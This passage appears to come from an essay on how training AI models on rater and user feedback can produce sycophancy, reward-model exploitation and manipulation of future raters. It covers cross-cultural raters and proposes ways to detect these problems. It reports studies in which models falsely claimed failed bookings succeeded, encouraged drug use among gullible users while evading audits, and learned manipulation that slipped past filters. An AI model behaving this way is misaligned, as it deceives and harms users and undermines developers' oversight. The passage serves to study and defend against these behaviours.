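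Even the flawed version resembles a situation that could arise in a global project. A developer might ask people who have never attended a Region 1 funeral whether the AI described the prayer respectfully. Like a reward model that can't see the story, these raters lack the information they need to answer. They can judge only whether the description sounds respectful, so an AI trained on their labels would learn to write descriptions that sound respectful, whether or not they are.

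Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users instead of evaluators. They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the booking system, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip.

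In another setting, users told the AI about a temptation such as drug use, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the AI learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would have seen very little wrong.

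Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the AI's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another AI filter out harmful conversations worked better, though in some cases the AI learned subtler manipulation that passed the filter. The simulation shows that ordinary training can teach an AI to target gullible users without anyone intending it, although targeting was easier than it would be with real users because the researchers wrote signs of gullibility into the users' descriptions.

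### What raters from many cultures change

Raters from different places can catch flaws that one group would miss. A reply that sides with the grandson may get high ratings if every rater comes from Region 1, where people tease each other about fasting, but raters in Region 3 would object to it. If the AI had to give everyone the same reply, flattery would raise its ratings less, because what pleases one group would often annoy another.

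But the AI doesn't have to give everyone the same reply. Suppose raters approve of the two possible answers at these rates:

| Reply | Region 1 | Region 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was oversensitive | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| You owe her an apology | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Whichever the user's region prefers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The best single answer for all regions earns a reward of 0.60, but an AI that can guess the user's region from their spelling, their language or the dish they mention can earn 0.90. The more the regions disagree, the more the AI gains from guessing, so the diversity that makes the proposal fair also increases the reward for tailoring answers to each region.

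The developer sometimes wants the AI to tailor its replies. A good adviser would consider how the grandmother's community regards such jokes. Tailoring becomes sycophancy when the AI changes something that shouldn't depend on the audience, such as a historical fact or whether a threat is acceptable. A compliance score of 0.90 would not distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, the developer could show raters in Region 1 both replies, explain who received each, and ask whether the difference is justified.

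Recruiting equal numbers of raters from both sides of a question wouldn't remove the bias towards agreement either. Shapira and colleagues point out that this bias favours whatever view the user has expressed, so it can favour opposite answers for users who disagree with each other.

The same researchers suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person already holds the view in question. They haven't tested this. If they are right, developers must make a tradeoff, because the raters who best understand a user's customs are also the most likely to share the user's mistakes. A rater from the same region who has no stake in the conversation might be a reasonable compromise.

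No published experiment seems to have trained an AI on raters from several cultures and checked whether it learned to tell each of them what they wanted to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models echoed users' political views more, but only when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. Users' demographic characteristics made no significant difference. This suggests an AI would respond more to clues about a person's opinions than to their nationality, but the evidence is indirect because the models weren't trained on those users' feedback.

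*Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) found that four models were 12 to 16 percentage points more sycophantic in Hindi than in English. The researchers call the result preliminary. They also adapted the Hindi questions to Indian culture, so language alone may not explain the gap. Still, a developer who tests for sycophancy only in English could easily underestimate it in other languages.

Tailored answers may also caricature a group's views. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites a finding that assigning a model a social identity changes its moral decisions much more than the same identity changes people's. An AI that guessed a user was from Region 3 might therefore lecture him about fasting more sternly than most people there would.

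### When the AI influences its later raters

If 85% of raters in Region 3 call the fasting joke a breach this year and 70% do in five years, the developer is supposed to retrain the AI. But people there will have spent those five years talking to the AI, and its jokes may have helped change their minds.

There is good evidence that conversations with an AI can change moral judgements in the short term. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants' judgements shifted after one eight-round conversation. *SWAY* (2026) cites studies in which sycophantic replies changed people's moral decisions even when the AI claimed to be reasoning neutrally. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which agreeable AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and others in which participants considered such AI less biased. People who don't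 notice an influence can't correct for it when they become raters. It is less clear whether these shifts last until a developer next collects labels.

Small effects could add up. Suppose 55% of people in a country find a joke acceptable, the AI treats it as acceptable, and each year 5% of those who still object adopt the AI's view. The share who object would fall from 45% to 27% in ten years, without anyone offering a new argument. Meanwhile, the developer would see the AI's measured agreement with the public rise.

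An AI trained to win approval for one reply at a time has no direct incentive to change people, so any influence on them would mostly be a side effect. Rewarding long-term satisfaction could create that incentive. It should discourage flattery that people later regret, as OpenAI hopes, but it also rewards an AI for making people easier to satisfy.

To separate the AI's influence from other causes, a developer could follow a comparison group with little exposure to AI. Suppose both groups start with 85% calling the joke a breach. After five years the figure is 70% among regular users and 80% in the comparison group. The estimated effect of the AI is

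$$(0.70 - 0.85) - (0.80 - 0.85) = -0.10$$

so 10 of the 15 points would be due to the AI, and the other 5 would have happened anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the AI, which is doubtful when people who avoid AI are older, poorer or more religious than those who use it. The developer could check the assumption against surveys from before the AI arrived. The comparison group may also pick up the AI's views from friends and newspapers, which would make its influence look smaller than it is.

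The samples would have to be large. If each survey sampled 100 new people from each group, the standard error of that estimate would be about 0.08, nearly as big as the effect. Reducing it to 0.025 would take about 1,000 people per group in each survey, or fewer if the surveys followed the same people over the years.

A randomised trial would be more convincing. The developer could recruit volunteers and randomly give half of them a version of the AI that declines to offer moral opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a partial model for the measurements. It reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India, and records how often an AI uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change.

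A change in people's views isn't bad just because the AI caused it. People in Region 3 might have learned from the AI that people who fast often tell such jokes themselves. A developer would have more reason to discount the new labels if the AI had invented that fact, or if people returned to their old view after learning how the AI had influenced them.

### Checking the AI against better judgements

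Developers can detect much of this by comparing the rule-compliance model's predictions with labels from new raters, and by asking those raters again after they have had time to think. The results over three rounds of training might look like this:

| Training | Predicted compliance | New raters, immediately | Same raters, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Round 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
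| Round 2 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Round 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

In round 2, raters still like the replies more than before, but fewer of them stand by that judgement later, which suggests that the AI is flattering or persuading them. In round 3, even their immediate approval falls while the prediction rises, so the AI is now also exploiting errors in the rule-compliance model. The developer should go back to the version from round 1.

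The standard remedy for prediction errors is to collect new labels, as DeepMind did repeatedly for Sparrow. Adding them to the training data corrects the reward model where the AI has learned to exploit it. Developers should also keep some raters' labels out of training, because otherwise the people testing the AI are the ones whose habits it has learned. A community with only a dozen raters can spare few for this, and the test fails if the held-out raters like flattery as much as the others do.

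Using several reward models makes errors harder to exploit. If three models give the reply with the stock phrase scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, training on the lowest score removes most of the phrase's benefit. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such combinations reduced overoptimisation, though one found they didn't eliminate it. The models can share a mistake if they learned from the same labels. A developer shouldn't train one model per region and treat the differences between them as errors, since those differences may be the moral disagreement the project is meant to record. It would be safer to train several models on different random samples of each region's labels.

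Flattery needs a separate defence, and Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a user's mistaken view. In the grandmother example, a penalty of 0.5 would bring the share of agreeing replies back to 30%, the level before training. This method requires detecting the mistake first, and in ethics agreement is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a dataset that labels each user claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader can distinguish justified agreement from sycophancy. For moral claims, raters would have to assign those labels, and people in different regions could disagree about them.

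Asking raters for their judgements after reflection protects best against persuasion, but it is slow, and whoever supplies the material for reflection can steer the result. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view. A developer could therefore show raters the grandmother's side of the story before asking them to judge again. Someone who keeps the fast should write that account, without any help from the AI that the raters are judging.
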